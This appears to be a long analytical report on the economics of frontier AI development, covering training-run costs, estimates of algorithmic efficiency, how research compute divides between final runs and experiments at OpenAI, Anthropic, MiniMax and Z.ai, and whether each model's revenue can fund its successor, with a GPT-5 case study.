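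|---|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under $139 million | under $114 million |
| Claude Fable 5, if Nesov's figure is right | 3 × 10^26 | $417 million | $341 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 | $1.3 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Anthropic's next large run, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10^27 | $2.1 billion | $1.7 billion |

Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay the last of these runs, the pretraining of its next frontier model, by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. If Nesov is roughly right about the run's size, Anthropic's record for training cost will soon rise severalfold, even though most of its 2026 models were cheap to train.

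The figure also excludes unreleased models. Anthropic had three between August and November, the last of them much stronger than anything it sold. According to backslashN, McCandlish confirmed that the total includes post-training. It is less clear whether the total includes compute used to generate training data, or to train a larger model that was then used to train a smaller one. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it.

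### The price of a fixed capability

The cost of training the best model available is different from the cost of matching last year's best, which falls quickly. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, estimated a few years ago that the cost of reaching any given capability falls about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years, even as the cost of frontier models rises. Most of the fall comes from more efficient algorithms, and some from cheaper hardware.

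DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was a better model, but it was trained with less than a sixth of the compute. The compute needed to match GPT-4 must therefore have fallen by a factor of at least 2.9 per year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a faster rate. By its main method, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Combined with hardware that improves 1.38 times a year, this would cut the cost of a fixed capability about eightfold a year. A model as good as GPT-4, which cost $40 million in 2023, would cost around $70,000 three years later. If efficiency improved only twofold a year, the low end of the paper's range, it would cost $1.9 million.

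### How researchers measure efficiency, and why they disagree

Estimating algorithmic efficiency requires each model's training compute, capability and release date. Capability is hard to compare over long periods because models soon get nearly everything right on most tests. Ho and colleagues therefore put many benchmarks on a single scale. Two models' scores can then be compared even if the models were never given the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests.

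One way to estimate a growth rate from these data is to choose a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute used by models that reach it falls over time. Another is to fit a statistical model in which capability depends on both compute and date. The sixfold figure comes from a statistical model, with intervals that run from 2 to 50 across model families. Ho and colleagues found a rate of about tenfold a year by directly observing models with similar scores, and a different statistical method gave twentyfold.

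Other researchers also disagree. An Epoch AI survey of their work lists central estimates of 3 to 16 times a year for progress in pretraining, with uncertainty ranging from almost no progress to 300 times a year. The survey's own guess, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

Much of the problem comes from small samples. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. This shows that OpenAI and xAI had different methods at the same time. Treating the difference as one month of progress would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Assuming in a statistical model that all companies have equally good methods on any given date is a similar mistake, and one critic calculated that it could make the true growth rate as little as a ninth of the estimate.

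Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, because developers publish little about it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability still rose from 130 to 140.5, a gain that a researcher looking only at pretraining would miss.

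Better algorithms may not be the main source of the gains. Epoch AI's survey attributes much of the improvement to better training data, including text written by other models. It also describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Some inventions thus save more as runs grow, so part of the apparent progress from new ideas could come from using a few old ones at larger scale. However, the evidence comes from tiny runs, and the researchers had to extrapolate by a factor of about 100,000 to reach models of a realistic size.

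Progress may also have accelerated in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 OpenAI models and found that the logarithmic measure of their pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. More compute explains some of this. If GPT-5 used about 10^26 FLOP, the compute used in OpenAI's flagship run grew ninefold in 13 months. On a logarithmic scale, that is only about one and a half times as fast as its growth between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, so better data or methods probably explain much of the rest. According to 机器之心's account of the same analysis, the improvement in general capability sped up much less than the fall in loss, so these results don't show that efficiency is now improving seven times faster.

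### Saving the gain or spending it

A developer can use an efficiency gain to spend less or to train a better model. Suppose it trained a model last year with 10^26 FLOP for $139 million, and its methods have since become six times as efficient. It can now train an equally good model for about $23 million. If it spends $139 million again, it gets a model that would have taken 6 × 10^26 FLOP with last year's methods. If it also uses five times as much compute, it gets a model that would have taken 30 times as much compute as last year's with the old methods, and it spends nearly $700 million before any savings from cheaper hardware.

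A company that wants to sell a cheap model can choose the first option. A company competing for the lead usually can't, because its rivals' models will have improved and nobody pays a premium for last year's best model. It has to use the gain to improve capability, and can choose only how much compute to add. Anthropic seems to have mostly chosen the second option for its 2026 releases, while GPT-6 Astra is closer to the third.

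The case for larger runs is that a rival with equally good methods and more compute should get a better model. Gains that grow with scale strengthen this case because a company that keeps its runs small will miss some of them. Kaplan's view that 10^26 FLOP may be enough depends on Anthropic's methods improving faster than its rivals can add compute. If rivals learn the same methods quickly, the company with the larger run should again have the better model.

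Some apparent savings only move costs out of the final training run, as with Meta's smaller Llama 4 models and Behemoth. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT itself.

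## How to count a year of research and development

A company's compute spending can rise steeply even if its models are cheap to train, because final training runs use only a small part of its compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models cost under $139 million to train, at $2 per H100-hour. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, enough for about 70 runs at $139 million each. Research accounts for more of the difference than serving customers does.

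### What surrounds the final run

Developers test most ideas on small models first, because a test with a hundredth of the compute costs about a hundredth as much. They retest the promising ones at larger scales, since some improvements disappear as models grow. Before the final run, they also do practice runs, often called derisking runs, to check that the design, data and code work together. Some large runs fail or produce a model that isn't worth selling, but the developer still pays for the chips.

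These costs add up even when each experiment is cheap. Suppose a final run costs $100 million. Three hundred experiments at a hundredth of its size cost another $300 million, ten at a tenth of its size cost $100 million, and one abandoned full-size run costs $100 million. The final run is then a sixth of the $600 million total.

Developers also use compute to generate synthetic training data and to test models for ability and dangerous behavior. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are tasks with a way to score the result. One environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug, plus tests that pass only once the model has fixed it. Environments add to the wage bill because people have to build them, and to the compute bill because the model has to attempt each task many times.

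R&D compute excludes staff pay and data licenses (payments to publishers and other owners for the right to train on their material). A company's yearly R&D compute therefore covers much more than the cost of its final runs but less than its research budget.

### How three companies divide their spending

Epoch AI compared spending at Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

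| Spending in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Inference compute | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | included in "other" | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | 2,900 (30%) | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute as a share of the total | 70% | 57% | 62% |

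All three companies spent more than half of their money on compute, and they spent more on compute for R&D than on compute for serving customers (inference). Z.ai spent about 20 times as much on R&D compute as on inference, while Anthropic, which had far more customers, spent one and a half times as much.

The Chinese companies' figures are more reliable because they come from the documents both published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's expenses from press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025. These showed revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. Epoch AI counted the reported $4.1 billion for training models as R&D compute.

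The inference figure is less certain. A reported gross margin of 40% implies that serving customers cost $2.7 billion, and Epoch AI treats all of that as inference compute. Gross margin usually also reflects costs such as customer support and payment fees, so Anthropic may have spent somewhat less on inference. The loss figure excludes depreciation, so the total leaves out the declining value of any equipment Anthropic owned.

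### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

The most detailed estimate of how a frontier developer splits its compute is for OpenAI in 2024. It starts from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute that OpenAI was amortizing over "multiple years".

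Epoch AI assumed that "multiple" meant two, so a $1 billion charge represented $2 billion of research compute in 2024. It added this to the $3 billion for training, since outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes research from training. This gives about $5 billion for R&D, compared with about $2 billion for inference.

Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced up to March 2025. The largest was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thought had probably used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $390 million, and the low and high ends give $130 million and $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the training compute in FLOP and converted it to dollars.

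Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that all of these final runs together made up 9.6% of the total, or about $480 million. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The estimate doesn't divide this amount further, so the cost of OpenAI's abandoned runs is unknown.

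The two-year assumption makes little difference to this result. If OpenAI had charged all of its research compute to the same year, R&D compute would be $4 billion and final runs would be 12% of it. With a three-year schedule, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share would be 8%. The cost of GPT-4.5 matters more, but even if that model cost $1.2 billion, final runs would be only about a quarter of the total.

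OpenAI was still projecting its spending for the last quarter of 2024 when it wrote the underlying documents. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Still, OpenAI earned about $3.7 billion in revenue that year and lost a lot of money, which is consistent with a compute bill of around $6 billion.

### Whether other companies show the same pattern

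Denain and Wu made the same comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai. They compared each company's R&D compute spending over a year with the estimated cost of final runs for models released in the year starting one quarter later. They shifted the release period because developers pay for most of the work before a release.

| | R&D compute | Final runs as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
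| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the R&D compute still includes whatever MiniMax spent developing them.

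The time periods also look doubtful. Epoch AI's comparison of the three companies gives $142 million as MiniMax's R&D compute spending for nine months, while Denain and Wu give almost the same amount for twelve months. For Z.ai, combining the two sets of figures would mean that spending jumped from $33 million in the second half of 2024 to $183 million in the next six months. If the true twelve-month totals are higher, final runs were an even smaller share of them.

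These are also shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP, because each dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations. Chips sit idle more often during research, between experiments or after a crash.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote more of their compute to final runs, because they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax fits this expectation. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But the share of compute Z.ai devotes to final runs is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right. Still, if experiments cost the leader nine times as much as its final runs, a follower that could skip most of the experiments would save far more than one that found cheaper chips.

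### What Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes some figures on the company's research compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, and AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

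Even these small percentages represent large sums. Anthropic spent about $760 million a week on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. If two thirds of that went to research, about the same share as in the first half of the year, safety work cost roughly $30 million that week and AI-driven research roughly $60 million. The two may overlap, because AI agents can also do safety research.

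Neither percentage separates final runs from experiments, so we can't tell from them whether OpenAI's 2024 pattern also holds for Anthropic. They also cover only a single week, and the split would look very different during a large training run. Anthropic published the figures to help outsiders follow the pace of AI development. It suggested that a developer could reserve some compute for safety or limit how much its AI research agents may use. The figures are Anthropic's own, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

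### How fast the bills are growing

You found that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion, about a 91-fold increase in a little over three years, or 4.2-fold a year.

| Compute spending | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | – |
| 2024 | – | about $7 billion |
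| 2025 | about $6.8 billion | over $15 billion |
| 2026 | about $18.8 billion in nine months | about $50 billion committed |

Anthropic spent about as much in 2025 as OpenAI had in 2024. It then spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first two quarters combined.

OpenAI's growth rate is a rougher estimate. Epoch AI described the company's 2025 spending as around three times its 2024 spending, but it is only a little more than double the $7 billion estimate for 2024. The 2026 figure is a commitment and would be more than triple the 2025 bill. Growth over the two years averages about 2.7-fold a year.

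Both companies have increased their spending faster than the world has added AI chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The companies must therefore be getting a larger share of the chips, paying more for them, or both. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, up from a smaller share a year earlier.

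### What the totals mix together

The fourfold growth covers both research and inference, and in Anthropic's case new customers don't account for all of it. Research took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Its share was probably about two thirds in the first half of 2026, since Downing reports that serving customers took less than a third. That puts R&D compute at roughly $6 billion for those six months, compared with $4.1 billion for all of 2025.

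The totals also mix price with quantity. About $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter bill, or roughly half, was for the more expensive short-term compute that Rijo described. If that capacity cost 50% more than the same chips under multi-year contracts, Anthropic could have bought all of that quarter's compute for about $8.2 billion. If it cost twice as much, the total would have been $7.4 billion. In either case, the amount of compute grew considerably more slowly than the bill.

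The line between research and inference is also becoming less clear. When a researcher asks an AI agent to write and test code, the company is running a trained model, as it does for customers, but for research. *Data Insights* also reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling roughly every month. That pace can't continue for long, since a year of it would be a 4,000-fold increase, but it could make this kind of inference a noticeable part of research spending.

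### Why better research tools may raise the bill

AI agents could make research cheaper by doing work that people used to do. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that they give a company a reason to buy more compute. The argument uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress depends on research labor, whether human or AI, and on the compute available for experiments:

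software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI agents double the amount of labor and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each additional dollar of compute also becomes 1.46 times as valuable, because researchers have more ideas to test. In this model, buying more chips therefore pays off until compute has doubled as well, if chip prices and the value of progress don't change.

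METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli calculates that the share falls below half after accounting for the growth in R&D compute. The exponents in the formula are guesses, though Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact form. The conclusion does depend on labor being a poor substitute for compute. If agents became good at predicting which experiments would fail, a company could skip those experiments and make the same progress with fewer chips. So far, Anthropic's compute bill has risen.

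### Dividing a year's research among its models

The full cost of one model depends on how much of the company's shared research is charged to it. That choice makes a large difference for OpenAI, which spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024.

The table below uses the middle of Epoch AI's range for each model. Costs for all runs except GPT-4.5's are based on $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. Together with some smaller models and updates, the final runs come to about $450 million, close to the $480 million that Denain and Wu's percentage implies. Sora Turbo generates video. The o-series models are OpenAI's first reasoning models, which it made by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini further.

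| | Final run only | Final run × 1.2 to 4 | $5 billion divided by final-run cost | $5 billion divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | $390 million | $470 million–$1.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.25 billion |
| GPT-4o | $31 million | $37–124 million | $350 million | $1.25 billion |
| Sora Turbo | $14 million | $17–56 million | $160 million | $1.25 billion |
| o-series | $2 million | $2–8 million | $22 million | $1.25 billion |

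The second column uses Cottier and colleagues' estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. Even a factor of 4 for every model accounts for only $1.8 billion of the $5 billion. One reason for the gap is that Cottier and colleagues counted only work toward a particular model, while a year's R&D compute also covers failed ideas and research for future models. Their range also comes from earlier models, and developers may now do more experiments per final run.

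Dividing the $5 billion in proportion to final-run costs assigns all of the money, but it assumes that models with expensive runs also needed the most research. This is hard to believe for the o-series. Its final runs were cheap because they started from finished models, yet OpenAI had to work out how to train a model to reason, which probably took many experiments. The $22 million this method assigns to the whole series is almost certainly too low.

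An equal division avoids that problem, but it assigns the same amount to GPT-4o as to GPT-4.5, and the result depends on what counts as a model. Counting GPT-4o mini separately would reduce each model's share from $1.25 billion to $1 billion.

Another option is to split research spending among products in proportion to their revenue. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, so its share of the company's $141 million in research spending would be about $46 million, compared with about $18 million for the final training run of Hailuo 02. The drawback is that this method assigns no development cost to a model that earns no revenue.

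The estimate also depends on which twelve months are counted. GPT-4.5's final run probably began in May 2024, so many of the experiments behind it must have taken place earlier, when OpenAI was spending less. If R&D compute was tripling every year, the twelve months starting six months earlier would have cost about $2.9 billion instead of $5 billion. Using that period would lower every figure in the last two columns by about 40%.

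The right method depends on the decision. A competitor that already knows how to build GPT-4.5 needs only the $390 million for the final run. When OpenAI was deciding whether to build it, it should have counted the final run and any experiments needed only for that model, but not research it would have done anyway. An investor has to help cover the whole $5 billion, however OpenAI divides it among its models. If GPT-4.5 had earned $1 billion after serving costs, it would have made a profit of about $600 million by the first column and a loss of $3.4 billion by the third.

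## How to test whether one model's revenue can pay for the next

An AI company can lose more money every year even if each of its models earns back what it cost, because its accounts for a year combine the income from one model with the cost of developing a much more expensive one. Dario Amodei made this argument in an August 2025 interview with John Collison on the Cheeky Pint podcast, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*.

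In Amodei's example, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023, and that model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion training a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the model for the following year.

| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of next year's model | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
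| 2023 | – | $100 million | loss of $100 million |
| 2024 | $200 million | $1 billion | loss of $800 million |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | loss of $8 billion |

Both models that have reached customers brought in twice what they cost, yet the losses keep growing. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes Amodei as saying, "If every model was a company, the model in this example is actually profitable."

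The numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of answering users' requests. Amodei acknowledged this but didn't think it changed the conclusion. He included serving costs in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In that version, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and brings in $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next model.

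### The self-funding condition

Four numbers are enough to test the argument. K is the cost of developing a model, and r is the model's lifetime revenue per dollar of that cost. m is the gross margin, and g is the growth factor, the cost of the next model divided by the cost of this one.

The model brings in rK, and mrK is left after serving costs. The next model costs gK. Therefore:

- the model pays for itself if mr > 1
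- it also pays for its successor if mr ≥ g
- otherwise, the gap to fill from outside is K(g − mr)

Amodei's 2025 example has r = 2 and g = 10, and m = 1 because it leaves out serving costs. The gap is $100 million × (10 − 2) = $800 million after the $100 million model, and $8 billion after the $1 billion model. These are the losses in the table.

The formula assumes K has already been spent and doesn't need to be repaid. If the company borrowed K and must repay it, one model's gross profit must cover both the debt and the next model, so mr has to reach 1 + g, plus interest.

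The example looks worse at a realistic margin, such as Anthropic's reported gross margin of about 40% for 2025. At that margin, if a model brings in $2 for every dollar spent training it, $1.20 goes to serving customers and the remaining 80 cents doesn't cover the training cost. The model would have to bring in $2.50 to break even.

Margins have changed quickly, though. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* puts Anthropic's margin at −94% in 2024, when the company spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026, the margin was above 80%, if compute is the only serving cost.

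| Assumptions, for a $1 billion model | r | m | g | mr | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 2025 example | 2 | 100% | 10 | 2.0 | $8.0 billion |
| Same, with a 40% margin | 2 | 40% | 10 | 0.8 | $9.2 billion |
| Same, with an 80% margin | 2 | 80% | 10 | 1.6 | $8.4 billion |
| Amodei's 2026 example | 4 | 75% | 10 | 3.0 | $7.0 billion |
| 40% margin, slower cost growth | 2 | 40% | 2 | 0.8 | $1.2 billion |
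| 80% margin, slower cost growth | 2 | 80% | 2 | 1.6 | $0.4 billion |
| Amodei's 2026 example, slower cost growth | 4 | 75% | 2 | 3.0 | none ($1 billion left over) |

The growth factor matters most in these examples. Raising the margin from 40% to 80% closes less than a tenth of the gap when costs grow tenfold, but two thirds of it when they double. Tenfold growth is a high assumption, since the record cost of a final training run has risen about threefold a year.

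All four numbers have to refer to one generation of models. If costs triple every year and a new model comes out every four months, g is only about 1.44. This doesn't necessarily make the condition easier to meet, because each model then has only four months to earn money, which lowers r too. For a company that replaces its models without a break, the self-funding condition is that gross profit covers development spending over the same months.

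### How the gap can close

**Cost growth can slow.** Amodei expects it to slow eventually, because compute is growing about threefold a year and no economy can keep up with that, even at the 10 or 20% annual growth he thinks AI might bring. Once developers reach the largest scale they can afford, each new model costs about as much as the last. Then g is about 1, and a model that earns back its own cost also earns enough to pay for its successor.

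A commenter on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows why it is hard for one model's revenue to pay for the next while a company is still expanding. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and a 50% gross margin. Serving customers with 50 units brings in enough to pay for all 100, leaving 50 for research. But suppose the company expects to have 300 units next year and to serve customers with 150 of them. To develop next year's model with as much compute as it will use to serve it, the company needs 150 units for research now, more than it has in total.

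Costs could also stop growing because the models stop improving. The company has then already paid for its last, most expensive model and may never recover the cost. A $10 billion model that earns $2 billion after serving costs leaves a loss of $8 billion. Amodei described this as a one-time loss, after which the business would return to its earlier size, but a company that borrowed the $10 billion might not survive it.

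**Returns per model can rise.** If each model costs ten times as much as the last, revenue has to grow tenfold just to keep r at 2. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues similarly that although AI keeps getting cheaper, customers' total spending has to rise for the industry's companies to become profitable.

Lower prices can help one model's revenue pay for the next. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, gave an example in a May 2026 podcast interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models when it launched Opus 4.5, and usage rose far more than it had expected. Rao said the company could afford the cut because it had become more efficient at serving the models.

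A price cut can raise revenue but lower gross profit if serving the model doesn't also become more efficient. Suppose a model brings in $100 million and costs $30 million to serve. If the company halves the price and usage triples, revenue rises to $150 million, but serving costs triple to $90 million, so gross profit falls from $70 million to $60 million. If serving also becomes twice as efficient, it costs $45 million and gross profit rises to $105 million.

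**The company can move research compute to serving customers.** In another invented example that Amodei gave Patel, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, and every dollar of compute used for serving supports $3 of revenue. The company has to order the compute before it knows how much customers will need, and research gets whatever they don't use.

| Compute for serving | Compute for research | Revenue | Profit before other costs |
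|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $70 billion | $90 billion | −$10 billion |
| $33 billion | $67 billion | $100 billion | about zero |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| $70 billion | $30 billion | $210 billion | $110 billion |

If each dollar of compute used for serving brings in $3 of revenue, moving a dollar of compute from research to serving improves the result by $3, because the compute bill stays the same. The $3 assumption is not extreme. Tunguz quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that a megawatt of compute costs $10 to $15 million, while Anthropic's revenue per megawatt has reached as much as $50 million, or $3.30 to $5 per dollar of compute.

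Amodei concludes that a developer profits when it underestimates demand and loses money when it overestimates demand. A profitable year could therefore mean the company had too little compute left for research, which would hurt its next model.

Anthropic can move compute in this way quite easily. Rao said that the same chip may serve customers in the morning and be used for model development in the evening, and that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars by selling the compute its own employees use. But he also said that Anthropic has a minimum level of compute for model development that "we will not go below", even if this makes it harder to serve customers. Anthropic's gap could shrink quickly in an emergency, but only until research reached that minimum, and only if enough customers wanted the extra capacity.

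Patel doubted that a developer would choose profit over research if AI were improving as fast as Amodei expects. Amodei answered that returns diminish. A model's performance rises with the logarithm of compute, so raising research compute from $50 billion to $70 billion, a factor of only 1.4, improves performance little. He thinks the company might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. This argument is reasonable for one company on its own, but it is weaker if a rival spends the extra money, because customers may pay a lot for a slightly better model.

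### Short lifetimes and cheaper rivals

The test depends on r, which depends on how long customers keep paying for a model. OpenAI replaced GPT-5 after about four months, and Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) think Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Their study for Epoch AI, *Can AI companies become profitable?*, compares frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value very fast.

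Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) links the company's slower third-quarter growth to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45% that quarter, so a developer can fall behind for a while without losing its customers.

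Customers who leave an old model often move to the same company's new one. Their departure shortens the old model's life, but it lowers the company's total revenue only if they go to a rival or pay less for the new model.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could push prices down. Dubach points out that if a free model matches a $10 billion model six months later, the developer may never earn its $20 billion. According to the LessWrong post, in May 2026 independent providers charged about $3.48 per million output tokens for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while leading developers charged $12 to $25 for their flagship models. Its author thinks the open-weight model is only slightly worse.

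The post takes the price difference as evidence that the leading developers have high margins. But a commenter replies that the biggest frontier models probably use 10 to 20 times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's model, and that their output could cost 20 to 100 times as much to produce. Part of the price difference must therefore reflect higher costs. Either way, many customers were paying several times more for a somewhat better model, so open-weight competition had not yet eliminated the premium. It still could if customers decide the cheaper models are good enough.

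Amodei responds to the worry about rivals by saying that only three or four companies can afford to compete. He refers to the Cournot model, in which each company decides how much to produce and the total determines the price. In its simplest version, with three identical companies, the price exceeds cost by a quarter of the difference between cost and the most any customer would pay. If serving a request costs $1 and the most any customer would pay is $9, the price is $3 and the gross margin is 67%.

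If the companies instead sell identical products and can undercut each other without limit, the price falls to cost. Amodei says models differ more than cloud services do, and cloud companies still make money. A shortage of chips also limits undercutting, because a company without spare capacity can't take all of its rivals' customers. This limit would weaken if chips became plentiful. Even with a 67% margin, a model can pay for the next one only if it brings in enough revenue, which at g = 3 means $4.50 for every dollar it cost to train.

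### Whether a company can stop training

A company with a profitable model may not be able to stop investing and collect the profits. Patel argued that a company that stopped would make money for about two months, until its model was no longer the best and its margins disappeared. If that is right, training the next model is a cost of staying in business, and each model's revenue must cover the next model's training as well as its own costs.

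Amodei agreed that training the next model is a big part of running a frontier developer. He expected developers to keep training at a steady cost once the growth levels off. Patel argued that they would then need new algorithmic improvements forever, because customers pay a premium only for a model that is better than the alternatives. Amodei disagreed. He expected high entry costs and differences between models to protect some of the margin.

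The LessWrong post instead argues that if no company in the industry can raise the money for a better model, current models won't become outdated and all the companies can keep selling them. This is a good reason to think that AI services would survive a funding crisis, but it is of little help to a company that runs out of money while its rivals can still train. Such a company may also owe payments for compute it no longer needs, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

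### Did GPT-5 earn back its cost?

Sevilla and colleagues tried to apply Amodei's argument to a real model. OpenAI doesn't publish revenue for individual models, so they studied everything it sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. This "bundle" includes ChatGPT subscriptions and older models such as GPT-4o. They published the study in January 2026 and revised it in March, after new information led them to raise their estimate of inference costs.

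They estimate that the bundle brought in about $6 billion and that inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. They put the gross margin at about 30%, with a 90% interval of 25 to 45%. Staff, marketing and administration for running the models cost about another $1.7 billion, which uses up nearly all of that profit before counting any research costs.

The revenue estimate is consistent with other figures. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, about $4 billion of it in the first half. Spreading the remaining $9.1 billion evenly over the second half gives $6.3 billion for GPT-5's 127 days.

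Development cost is harder to estimate because OpenAI's models share much of their research, so Sevilla and colleagues simply counted everything OpenAI spent on R&D between the release of o3 on April 16 and the release of GPT-5. They estimated this at about $5 billion, or 35% of the $15 billion OpenAI spent on R&D in 2025, including staff and data.

The 35% looks too high, because those 113 days are 31% of the year and two thirds of them fall in the first half, when OpenAI was spending less. If spending grew 2.3-fold over the year, as Sevilla and colleagues assume, the period accounts for about 29% of the year's total, or $4.3 billion. Even with this lower estimate, GPT-5 falls well short of paying for itself.

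| Version of the estimate | Gross profit | Development cost | mr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues' figures | $2.0 billion | $5.0 billion | 0.4 |
| With 29% of the year's R&D | $2.0 billion | $4.3 billion | 0.5 |
| Same, counting only the cost of serving paying users | $3.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 0.9 |
| Same as the second row, after Microsoft's share | $0.8 billion | $4.3 billion | 0.2 |

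The third row shows how much free users matter. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025 and almost as much on everyone else. OpenAI has to pay for the free service even if it counts as marketing. The last row subtracts the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft. Sevilla and colleagues leave this payment out because it divides profits between two companies and isn't a cost of running a model. It still leaves OpenAI with less money for its next model, although Microsoft also pays some revenue back.

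At about half a billion dollars of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed roughly nine months to earn back $4.3 billion, but it had only four. To break even in those four months on revenue of $6 billion, it would have needed a gross margin of about 72%.

GPT-5 was even further from paying for its successor. On the same assumptions, OpenAI spent about $6.3 billion on R&D during GPT-5's four months, which is $4.3 billion more than its gross profit. OpenAI had to cover the difference with money from others or cash it had already raised.

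Counting gross profit over a longer period narrows the shortfall but doesn't close it. Sevilla and colleagues combined GPT-5 and its updates with GPT-5.2, which replaced it in December. By early March 2026, these models had earned about $4 billion in gross profit, against a development cost of more than $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought the models might break even after three more months, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by mid-May, before that time was up.

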